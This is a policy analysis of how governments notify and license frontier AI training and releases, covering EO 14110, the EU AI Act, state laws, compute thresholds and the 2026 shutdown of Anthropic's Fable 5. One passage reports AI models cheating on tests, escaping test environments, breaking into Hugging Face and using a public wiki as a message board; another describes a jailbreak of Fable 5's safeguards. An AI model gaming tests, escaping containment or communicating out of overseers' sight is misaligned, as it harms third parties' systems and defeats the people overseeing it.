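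The 2026 policy adds a requirement that institutions receiving federal money for life sciences tell their main funder each year about any banned or reviewable research that others pay for. The government then learns of the work but gains no new power to stop it. The policy only encourages institutions without federal money to follow the rules, and warns that refusal may count against them if they apply for funds later. It does not ban purely computational work, including the design of new biological agents, unless the work involves a foreign country or organisation on the government's list of concerns.

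Ending all dangerous gain-of-function research would require an act of Congress, as the policy acknowledges. Until then, a company that takes no federal money can carry out an experiment that NIH may not fund, and it does not have to tell HHS about it unless the microbe is on the select agent list.

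## Duties to notify large training runs

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, was the first American rule to require AI developers to tell the government about large training runs. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government demand information from industry. The order applied to companies spending their own money, whereas American controls on virus research hardly reach laboratories that take no federal money.

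### The American order of 2023

Executive Order 14110 required developers to report to the Commerce Department if they were training or planning to train a model using more than 10^26 operations. The threshold was 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Reports covered the training, the protection of the weights and the results of safety tests. Companies also had to report computing clusters able to perform more than 10^20 operations per second. Caputo (2025) notes in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that the Commerce Secretary was meant to replace these figures with new definitions. The order imposed no waiting period and gave no power to stop a run, so it was only a reporting duty.

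BIS, which also runs the chip controls, proposed a permanent system in September 2024. Each quarter, companies would have had to tell BIS whether they had started a run above the threshold or planned to start one within six months, and then answer written questions. BIS expected no more than 15 companies to exceed the reporting thresholds. The rule never took effect. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 and issued his own order on frontier models in June 2026.

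The public knows little about what officials learned, because companies' answers were confidential. The White House announced in January 2024 that companies had begun reporting, and BIS ran a pilot survey that year. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that the first released model above the reporting threshold was xAI's Grok 3, in February 2025, four weeks after the order was repealed. Officials could have received reports of planned or ongoing runs, but the order ended before they could compare those reports with a released model above the threshold.

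### The European notice

The EU AI Act covers developers that put general-purpose models on the European market, wherever they are based (text reproduced by the law firm Osborne Clarke, 2026). The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm, if its training takes more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure.

The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. Under the Commission's guidelines, developers are expected to estimate the compute before a large run begins, so the notice should normally arrive around the start of training. The notice must show that the model meets the threshold. The developer may also argue that the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can reject that argument. If it does, or if the developer makes no such argument, the developer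 must assess and reduce the model's risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents.

The Commission also has a call-in power to classify a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts. Under the articles reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman, the developer can ask for a reassessment, but not until six months after the decision.

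The EU rule has no waiting period, so a developer can keep training after it files and can release the model without hearing from the Commission. Early notice still gives officials some time. If a developer files in the first week of a three-month run, then spends two months on post-training and tests, officials have nearly five months before release, compared with 30 days for a first review of an American merger. But they begin with very little information, because companies that signed the Commission's Code of Practice hand over their full safety report only around the time of release.

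### What the Act bans outright

Article 5 of the same Act bans AI systems that manipulate people, exploit their vulnerabilities or score them in ways that threaten their rights (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). A European Commission notice lists two more bans that took effect on 2 December 2026, on systems that generate sexually explicit content without consent and on those that generate child sexual abuse material. The maximum fine is 7% of worldwide turnover, more than twice the maximum for breaking the rules on general-purpose models.

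These bans cover particular uses, which lawmakers could describe in advance and thought harmful in nearly every case. None depends on a model's size or general ability, so Article 5 does not forbid training runs, however large. Police may still use live facial recognition in public places for a few purposes, such as finding a kidnapping victim, if a judge or independent authority approves it first, so that ban includes a licence requirement.

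National authorities enforce the bans for most AI systems, and the Commission acts mainly where one company supplies both the system and the model underneath it. Article 5 doesn't require companies to file anything, so officials depend on complaints, informants and their own investigations.

### What the Commission can do after a notice

Developers had to comply with the rules on general-purpose models from August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Since then its AI Office has been able to demand documents, test models, and order developers to reduce the models' risks. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) notes that testing can include access to source code. In the most serious cases, the Commission can restrict a model's sale in the EU, or withdraw or recall the model.

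The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the Commission can also fine a developer for answering its questions falsely or incompletely or for refusing access to a model. An implementing regulation in force since 10 August sets out how the Commission appoints outside experts for tests and how companies can defend themselves, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

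The European system is a weak form of notification regime because the Commission can intervene but there is no waiting period. Like the system for agreements between companies that Europe abolished in 2004, it lets a company that files go ahead unless the Commission acts. Unlike the AI Act, however, the earlier system protected filers from fines. Developers have less reason to hide a training run than cartels had to hide price-fixing, because training a large model is lawful and a notice of it contains little that could convict them.

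The European Commission calls technical discussions with developers its "first tool of choice" and says most of the relevant developers have signed the Code of Practice. Its public explanations of the enforcement system do not include the number of notices it has received.

### The first months of enforcement

Christoph compares the AI Office unfavourably with the Commission's team for regulating online platforms, which has more staff and years of experience in competition cases. The Office has more than 140 employees, over 40 of them in its safety unit, according to Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (July 2026) put the unit responsible for the new powers at 36 people. The think tank Pour Demain recommends at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

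The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, whose firm represents model developers, describes the supervision before August as very cooperative. More than 30 companies had to explain how they complied with copyright rules, and developers of the most advanced models also answered questions about security, outside testing and monitoring after release. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* quotes Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, as saying that some developers received no request because officials had been in close contact with them for months.

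By then the Commission was already dealing with a harder case. In July two OpenAI models that were trying to cheat on a test escaped from the test environment, reached the internet through a previously unknown software flaw and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic and Google later disclosed that their own models had gained access to other organisations' systems during tests.

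Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that the Commission is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Constantin's account of the story in *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026), both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests. Virkkunen has confirmed sending requests but has not named the companies.

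The duty to report incidents also produced mixed results. OpenAI filed a report after its agents used a wiki in the Austrian city of Graz as a message board. Cornelißen notes that the company's leaders reportedly knew about this weeks before OpenAI publicly admitted it, and that the Commission would not say when the report arrived. OpenAI filed no report on an incident in May, when its models got out of a test and interacted with RubyGems, a software distribution service. Soares (2026) reports in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* that the Commission acknowledged this. Outside researchers had published their findings on the attack by then, but the rules required OpenAI to tell the Commission itself.

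These cases raise the question of whether the Act applies to a model before release. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and some lawyers conclude that the Commission has no authority over a test that goes wrong. The Commission told Soares that developers' duties last from the start of the large pre-training run until the model's retirement. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, sees no clear consensus, because lawmakers designed the Act around products and the moment they go on sale. Brando Benifei, who led the negotiations on the Act for the European Parliament, believes the powers are sufficient but the Office needs more resources and political support.

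The Commission has the better argument that the duty to notify covers models still in training, since the duty would make little sense otherwise. Its position on stopping a model is weaker, because the Act provides for restricting, withdrawing or recalling a product, and a company cannot recall something it has never sold. A developer that trains a dangerous model and uses it only internally could therefore have to notify the Commission, even though the Commission would have little power to intervene.

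Even a restriction on sale might not achieve much. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a developer can say it has fixed the problem, or that it has shut the model down and switched to another. Pandit suggests that officials spell out the safeguards they could demand, such as cutting off internet access until the developer solves a safety problem.

### The state laws

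Three American states require developers to report but give officials no power to stop a model. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It requires developers to publish risk assessments and report incidents, and it protects employees who raise concerns, according to Center Forward (2026), a policy group. Its strictest requirements apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models above 10^26 operations. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation, while the maximum European penalty for a company with $10 billion in revenue would be $300 million.

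The revenue test makes the law harder to avoid, for the reason Ball gave when proposing thresholds for companies. But a startup with billions of dollars in funding and little revenue is exempt from the heaviest duties, no matter how large its model is.

New York's RAISE Act applies from January 2027. Developers must report serious incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The bill that the legislature first passed in June 2025 would also have prohibited the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with each company applying the prohibition to its own model. The final law, which the governor negotiated with legislators, follows California's approach and omits that prohibition.

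Illinois legislators passed a similar bill in 2026 with almost no opposition. Fortune (2026) reports that the bill adds an independent auditor to check whether developers follow their own safety policies. The audit responds to Kwon and Casper's complaint that California cannot verify the information it receives, but checking compliance does not establish whether the policies are good enough.

| Rule | Compute threshold | Notice of training | Waiting period | Power to stop a model |
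|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110, 2023 to 2025 | 10^26 | Yes | None | None |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Yes | None | Can restrict, withdraw or recall it in the EU |
| California, SB 53 | 10^26 | No | None | None |
| New York, RAISE Act | 10^26 | No | None | None |

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) calls the rationale for the states' approach "trust but verify". *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, explains that governments may fix bad rules in place if they act too early, and may leave the public exposed if they wait. SB 53 is meant to produce the evidence for better rules later. It lets companies design their own safety practices, because they have most of the expertise, but requires them to disclose the evidence behind those practices.

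This resembles the case for notification in Loss and colleagues' model, in which filings suit officials who are still learning. But the evidence has to be good, and Singer and colleagues themselves say that California must strengthen its system for evaluating models and make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. One of the writers has since moved to Anthropic and another to the state office that receives the reports, so both now have a stake in the result. California's first public summary of incidents is not due until 2027, so outsiders can't yet tell what the state has learned.

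Governments still differ on basic terms. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares American state bills with foreign rules up to June 2026, warns that seemingly small disagreements over definitions and scope have often held up legislation.

### What a compute threshold misses

The European, Californian and New York laws use training compute to decide which developers must comply. Caputo notes that large runs need scarce chips and a lot of energy, which only a few rich companies can pay for, so officials know whom to watch. Knowing whom to watch becomes harder if developers find other ways to improve their models.

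*Fine-tuning* is further training of an existing model. European guidelines treat a company that modifies someone else's model as its developer only if the modification uses more than a third of the original compute. Suppose a company releases the weights of a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, and two other companies fine-tune it in turn, each using 9 × 10^24 operations. The final model has had 60% more training compute than the original, but neither later company reached a third, so neither has to notify. California adds fine-tuning and later modifications to the total, which covers a developer that splits its own training into stages.

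*Distillation* trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. A developer could train a model with 2 × 10^26 operations, keep it in-house, and use it to teach a model that needs only 8 × 10^24. The smaller model may have much of the larger one's ability while falling below both the European and American thresholds. The EU counts the computation used to generate artificial training data, which covers part of the larger model's contribution. Treasury's rule on investment in China counts the compute of both models.

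Models can also become more capable after training. Reasoning models produce better answers when they spend more computation on each question, and that computation does not count toward the training total. Caputo argues that the European threshold may miss the real source of such a model's abilities unless officials interpret "cumulative compute" quite broadly. Better tools and instructions can improve a model too, with almost no additional compute. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (2025) warns that the Code of Practice could become marginal if officials fail to classify the right models.

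Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, estimated that algorithmic progress halved the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that pace, a model that needed 10^25 operations in 2023 would need about 4 × 10^23 three years later. A developer could then match the models that worried lawmakers in 2023 with less than a twentieth of the compute that triggers a notice.

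Even an honest count is imprecise. The Commission accepts estimates that developers believe to be accurate within 30%, so a developer that reports 9 × 10^24 floating-point operations may have used nearly 1.2 × 10^25. That margin is reasonable for a presumption that the developer can contest, but it would be a serious weakness in a ban, because a small error could change whether a run was judged lawful.

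Despite these problems, a developer can estimate compute before training starts, without relying on the kind of forecast that made referrals of virus research unreliable. Regulators can therefore best use a compute threshold to determine who must file, then use evaluations and the call-in power to decide what happens next. The AI Act has this structure, although the call-in power helps only if the AI Office learns about models that nobody has to report.

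### How many models will cross the line

A fixed threshold also catches more models each year as chips improve and budgets grow. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that tens of models would probably pass the European threshold within months. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecast that 103 to 306 models would exceed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, and that 45 to 148 would exceed 10^26.

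Epoch AI had counted just over 30 models above 10^25 by mid-2025, so Kumar and Manning's forecast implies between 20 and 80 new ones a year. If a thorough evaluation takes four people three months, a team of 36 that did no other work could evaluate 36 models a year. That would be enough at the low end of the forecast but would cover less than half of the models at the high end. The same staff also answer incident reports, read safety documents and prepare cases. Several models may come from one company and share much of their documentation, which would reduce the work.

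Raising the threshold would cut the number of notices. France and Germany have pushed for this to ease the burden on their own companies, Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*. The Commission can change the threshold without new legislation. *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) lists a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for 2026, but by April the Commission had not committed to a change. It gave low priority to work on the other criteria for systemic risk, which would catch efficient models that the compute threshold misses.

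Raising the threshold to 10^26 operations would give officials fewer ordinary models to read about, but more developers could build a dangerous one without telling anybody. When Congress raised the merger notification threshold in 2001, antitrust agencies stopped receiving notice of many small deals between competitors. The European Commission can designate a model below the threshold without a filing, but it would need staff to look for candidates.

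Kumar and Manning also tested a moving threshold that covers every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest run so far. It would cover a median of 14 to 16 models a year through 2028, few enough for a small office to examine properly. But a developer would not always know whether it had to file, because competitors keep the size of their runs secret. The regulator would have to publish the threshold each year, as the FTC does for mergers, and could do so only if the developer of the largest model had reported its compute accurately.

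## The US government and frontier model releases in 2026

After January 2025 the United States had no federal compute threshold for frontier models, so officials dealt with the models of 2026 one company at a time. On 2 June they announced a voluntary notification scheme, and ten days later they imposed a licence requirement on Anthropic. These measures are the closest the country has come so far to testing notification and licensing on the same technology.

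### From Mythos to the executive order

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find unknown flaws in widely used software and combine them into working attacks on its own. Anthropic did not release it to the public. It first gave access to 12 American technology and financial companies through its Project Glasswing programme, so that they could repair their systems before attackers had similar tools. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic then added about 40 software companies in consultation with American security agencies.

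No law required that consultation, but officials soon had a say in who could use the model. According to *US to Evaluate Upcoming Models*, the White House opposed a plan to add 70 more organisations, citing national security and doubts that Anthropic had enough computing power to serve both them and the government. Officials later approved a list of 111 organisations, many overseas. Anthropic then told officials that it had added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of links to China. Herrera and Nolan, citing *The Washington Post*, say that this damaged officials' trust in Anthropic and that the National Security Agency (NSA) was pushing for emergency export controls before the next release.

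The government also sought earlier access to models. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing unit, already had access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's major models before and after release. In early May it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) described this as a sharp change for an administration that had put rapid innovation first.

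President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June. Under the order, the director of the NSA decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using classified tests of how well they can attack computer systems. A developer may ask whether its model is covered. If it is, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and may choose those partners together with officials. Every step is voluntary, and the order states that nothing in the section on this process authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

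Earlier drafts reportedly set the period at 90 days, according to WSGR Data Advisor, a law firm's publication. EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* notes that industry representatives had argued the longer period would slow releases.

The scheme resembles the US merger filing system, with its 30-day wait, but filing is voluntary. It also lacks some of the deadlines that protect merging companies. Officials have no time limit for deciding whether a model is covered, and the order does not limit how long access can be restricted to trusted partners. The test covers only hacking ability, so a model with dangerous knowledge of biology but ordinary hacking skills falls outside the scheme. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of further gaps if major developers decline to take part or if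 30 days is too short to find the risks.

### The letter of 12 June

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Mythos 5 went to a small number of Glasswing partners, and Fable 5, which had much stronger safeguards against misuse, went to the public. *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026) cites a source close to Anthropic who said the company had notified the government of the release date several times and officials had not objected. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic wrote that the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and several private organisations had spent thousands of hours in total helping to test the safeguards before launch.

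Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a "jailbreak", a way of prompting Fable 5 that got around some of its safeguards, and told Anthropic. According to Herrera and Nolan, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials on 11 June during a call about something else, and the officials encouraged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning.

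Accounts of what happened on 12 June conflict. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the company got a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take down both models because of an unspecified "national security threat". According to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026), David Sacks, the White House adviser, wrote that the administration had asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. These accounts can all be partly true if Anthropic understood the morning's calls as a technical discussion and officials thought they were giving a warning.

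At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Until further notice, the company needed an individual licence before giving any foreign national anywhere in the world access to either model, and it faced criminal and civil penalties for violations. Lutnick gave no reasons, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). American export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, so the letter also applied to Anthropic's foreign employees.

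Commerce's letter did not restrict American users, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone by about 10 p.m. Amazon's reported technique got around the safeguards on Fable 5, but the letter also covered Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards to get around and was already available only to selected partners. The earlier quarrel over the partner list may explain why Lutnick included Mythos 5.

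### How the controls ended

Anthropic sent technical staff to Washington that weekend, but the talks had stalled by 16 June. Ten days later Lutnick sent a second letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), that let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to the organisations listed in an annex without a licence. The exemption also covered those organisations' foreign employees and Anthropic's own. Lutnick cited safeguards and a commitment by Anthropic to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", without saying what that meant. He also kept the right to revise the licence requirements if circumstances changed, according to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*. Fable 5 remained under the controls until 30 June, and users regained access the next day.

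By then, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and blocks dangerous ones. It stopped Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, but it also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Anthropic had also promised to give designated officials early access to models that substantially advance abilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, and to assign staff and computing power to the government's tests. It will notify officials when it finds a serious jailbreak.

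Anthropic described these as partly a continuation of existing work, and neither side has published a formal agreement. In effect, the company accepted for its own models something close to the notice that the executive order left voluntary.

### The preview of GPT-5.6

On 26 June, the day of Lutnick's second letter, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6. The company had shown the government its plans and the model's capabilities before launch. At the government's request, it first released the model to a small group of partners whose participation it had disclosed to officials. Sam Altman, its chief executive, called the limited release "bad news" because the company had planned an open launch. According to the Center for American Progress, Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had approved a broad release.

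| | Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| What officials had before release | Repeated notice of the date and a chance to test the safeguards | A preview of the plans and the model's capabilities |
| When they stepped in | Three days after release | Before release |
| What they used | A compulsory licence, imposed by letter | A request |
| Who went without the model | All users, including Americans | Everyone except a small group of partners |
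| How long it lasted | 18 days | 12 days |

Notification worked better for OpenAI's customers than prohibition did for Anthropic's. OpenAI's customers waited 12 days for a model they had never used, while Anthropic's lost one they had begun to build into their work. The delay also gave officials time to examine GPT-5.6 while few people could misuse it. But nobody has published what officials tested or found in those 12 days, so outsiders cannot tell whether the delay made anyone safer.

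Anthropic had also given notice, but this did not reveal the problem. The government's testers either missed Amazon's technique or considered it harmless, and Amazon found it within two days of the release. Ottaviani and Wickelgren point out that some facts emerge only after a project goes ahead. A model has far more testers once the public can use it, so a review before release needs a reliable way for them to report problems afterwards. In June the report reached the Treasury Secretary because Jassy happened to be on the phone.

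Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the Commerce Department, has since denied that a call prompted the letter. At a congressional hearing in July, he said the letter rested on the department's own evaluation of the risk of spreading the model, according to S&P Global (2026). If so, officials had much of the relevant information before 9 June, when they could have objected without affecting users.

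CFIUS clearance protects a foreign buyer from a later order to sell, but the government's silence gave Anthropic no protection. Developers still have a reason to give notice, because they fear a letter like Lutnick's. Kessler told the same hearing that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the path in the executive order. On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 after hearing no objection, as a developer would under a notification regime. Less than three weeks later OpenAI held back a model it was ready to release and began the wider launch only after the government agreed, as it would under a licence requirement.

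### Was the shutdown justified?

The government's security case starts from Mythos's capabilities. Fable 5 runs on the same underlying model, so anyone who fully bypassed its safeguards would have a tool that Anthropic itself thought too dangerous for the public. Bessent was particularly worried about attacks on the financial system. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had shown a "lack of seriousness" and could have avoided the controls by pausing access or moving to fix the flaw. Officials told Politico that the controls were a last resort.

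Anthropic replied that Amazon's technique did not unlock the dangerous abilities. The technique had led Fable 5 to identify some software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw. When Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models, several weaker ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and every model tested could write the same demonstration. Katie Moussouris, a security expert who reviewed Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, found that the technique amounted to asking the model to "fix this code", according to Fortune (2026). She told Axios that defenders need AI models to do this.

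On the public evidence, Anthropic has the stronger technical argument, though nearly all of that evidence comes from Anthropic or an expert it chose. Officials gave the company their evidence only verbally, and the two sides had no agreed measure of how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic has since proposed one with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It scores a jailbreak by how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into an attack and how easily others can discover it. Amazon's technique would score low on the first criterion if Anthropic's tests are right, but high on the last, since almost anyone could think of it. An official who cared most about how fast a technique could spread might therefore have been alarmed by the same report.

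The legal basis is weaker than the security case. Commerce often sends private "is informed" letters about particular chip buyers, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of this letter unprecedented. Lutnick relied on a power over emerging technologies and a rule against helping the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the intelligence risk has a factual basis in the public record, but finds no precedent for using the military intelligence rule to require a licence for every foreigner in every country.

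Mayer Brown adds that the bureau advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over the internet is not an export, and those opinions are still on its website. Fable 5's users received only the model's answers, never the model. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground", partly because courts have treated published computer code as protected speech. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the letter, but the government has since lifted the controls, so a court may never rule on whether the letter was lawful.

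The procedure also drew objections from two Democratic and two Republican members of the House. In a letter to Lutnick, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), they asked whether he had followed the interagency and public notice process that the law on emerging technologies requires, what would make him lift the restriction, and who would decide. Kessler said in July that letters imposing such restrictions, unlike ordinary licence applications, do not need the agreement of the State, Defense and Energy departments.

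Some suspected that the administration was punishing Anthropic. In February the Pentagon had labelled the company a "supply chain risk" after it refused to let the military use its models without limits on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. Sacks denied any connection. Within two weeks, officials also held back GPT-5.6, from Anthropic's competitor OpenAI, which is some evidence for his denial, although they treated OpenAI more gently.

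The Center for American Progress, which regards the whole system as licensing without a statute, calls the letter a stark contradiction of the executive order. The two are formally compatible, because the order's disclaimer limits only the section on the voluntary framework and a later clause preserves agencies' existing powers. But a developer cares little which section a threat comes from, and Lutnick said that his department had worked to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

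Many critics of the letter accept that the government needs an emergency power. The Center for American Progress says the action may have been legitimate and wants Congress to create a temporary power to restrict a model, subject to court review. Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a transparent process set by statute. Five Democratic senators wrote in August that officials may have been responding to real dangers, but that even justified interventions do harm if the standards are opaque.

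The senators' letter, from the Office of Sen. Gillibrand (2026), also says that uncertainty about American models favours Chinese ones, and notes that one Chinese developer's share price roughly doubled after the shutdown. The rise reflects what investors expected and doesn't show that customers switched.

A short suspension while testers checked Amazon's report would be fairly easy to defend. Officials could not know at once how far the bypass reached, and Anthropic took less than five hours to withdraw the model, which it ran on its own servers. Keeping the controls in place for 18 days, without any published statement of what Anthropic had to do to end them, is harder to justify.

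### The unpublished framework

The executive order gave officials 60 days to design the voluntary framework. On 3 August the White House said it had met the deadline but would not say what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Axios, *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). Officials went over it with companies the next day, and sources told Axios that only participants would see the details (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026). The AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia among them.

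A coalition from left and right called for publication of the White House framework for testing AI models. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, adds that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported on 10 September that the framework was still unpublished. The advocacy group Protect Democracy sued for the records and received 132 pages, which disclosed very little, according to Marcus (2026) in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*. Gold (2026), in *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*, reported that Democrats in Congress were still pressing for answers in October. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, could not establish which models the framework covers, or whether a developer that takes part may still share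 its models with foreign governments.

There are good reasons to keep the tests secret. A developer that knew the questions could train a model to do badly on them, and a hacker could learn which weaknesses worry the NSA. A secret threshold also prevents developers from aiming just below it. These reasons do not justify keeping the procedure secret. Under merger law, companies' filings are confidential, but the thresholds, the deadlines and the standard that officials apply are public. A small developer outside the framework cannot find out when it should ask for a review, how long one takes or how to contest the result.

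### The September accord and the December deadlines

On 29 September, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed an accord with the White House that contained four commitments without dates. The companies agreed the dates on 3 December at a meeting with the administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, which the Director of National Intelligence chairs. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines. By 31 December, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee that reviews compliance.

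The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline to finish their work. None of the dated steps requires a company to tell the government about a model before training or releasing it, so the accord adds supervision inside the companies but does not give officials notice. The accord could improve the information officials receive under the framework if auditors check the test results that companies hand over. The companies will choose and presumably pay the auditors, so the auditors have some reason to be lenient. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, although Microsoft had agreed in May to let the government test its models.

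### Who reviews the models

CAISI does much of the government's technical work on frontier models. Kessler told Congress that assessing models is CAISI's job, not his own bureau's. Yet the executive order had the NSA decide which models to cover. It also put the Treasury, the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency in charge of designing the framework, and gave Commerce only a consulting role. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* describes a fight inside the White House over who should review the strongest models.

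The same Gizmodo article, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reports that officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while agencies carried out the executive order. The pause makes the centre's judgement hard to use as evidence. Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards on Fable 5 and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If the centre had published that finding about the old safeguards, it would have weakened the case for the shutdown, but the only public evidence of the finding is Anthropic's statement.

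The government later renamed the centre the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In November the Associated Press reported that officials there had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office (PBS News, *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety*, 2026). This arrangement could speed up a decision in an emergency. It also brings the testers closer to the politicians who decide on releases, and companies with good or bad relations with the administration will reasonably wonder whether that affects the test results.

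Funding is also uncertain. The Congressional Research Service notes that the executive order relies on existing budgets and leaves unclear what resources agencies have for tasks such as building the classified tests. A proper review might take 2,000 hours of testing, the least that Anthropic's "thousands of hours" could mean. If a full-time tester works 160 hours a month, finishing one review within 30 days would take about 12 or 13 testers. If six companies each submitted two or three models a year, the reviews would occupy about 12 to 19 testers year-round.

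That is about half the size of the European unit that enforces the rules on general-purpose models, so the number of models need not overwhelm a national testing centre. The calculation leaves out the NSA's own tests, reports of jailbreaks after release, and the possibility of two models arriving at once. On 26 June, officials were handling both GPT-5.6 and the partial return of Mythos 5.

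## Licensing bills and proposed bans on superintelligence

No federal statute governs the release of a frontier model, so officials relied on export law and informal requests in June 2026. By early December, members of Congress had proposed three detailed bills to fill the gap. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes a common design in which a new regulator in the Commerce Department would run a system of evaluations and the government could block a dangerous model.

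None of the three bills is close to becoming law. Unfinished bills lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce them in a Congress that Democrats control. The bills would also need President Trump's signature, and he has resisted recent calls for more oversight, as Cappelletti reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

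### Three bills with one regulator

Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. The bill would create a licence requirement under which developers need approval before releasing an advanced model, so a model would stay off the market if officials did not act. Private "independent verification organisations" would evaluate the models. Hashim and colleagues remark that the bill would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. Because the requirement applies to release, it would not by itself cover a model that a company keeps for its own use.

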